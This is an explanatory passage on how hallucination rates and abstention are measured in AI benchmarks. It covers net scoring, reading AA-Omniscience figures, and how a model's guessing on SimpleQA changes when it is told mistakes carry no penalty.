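Some developers now publish measures that count mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5 for every question. Figures for later models are easy to misread. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a test called AA-Omniscience. It also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so the 86% can't be a share of all questions. It is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, with abstentions making up the rest. If so, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

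As long as the best-known rankings use accuracy, a developer who teaches a model to abstain risks a lower place. Telling the model how its answers will be scored removes much of that conflict. When GPT-5-mini was told that mistakes had no penalty, it abstained on 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above the 20.2% that o4-mini scored with the same instructions. Only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct, so a user who had not asked for guesses was better off without them unless a mistake did almost no harm.
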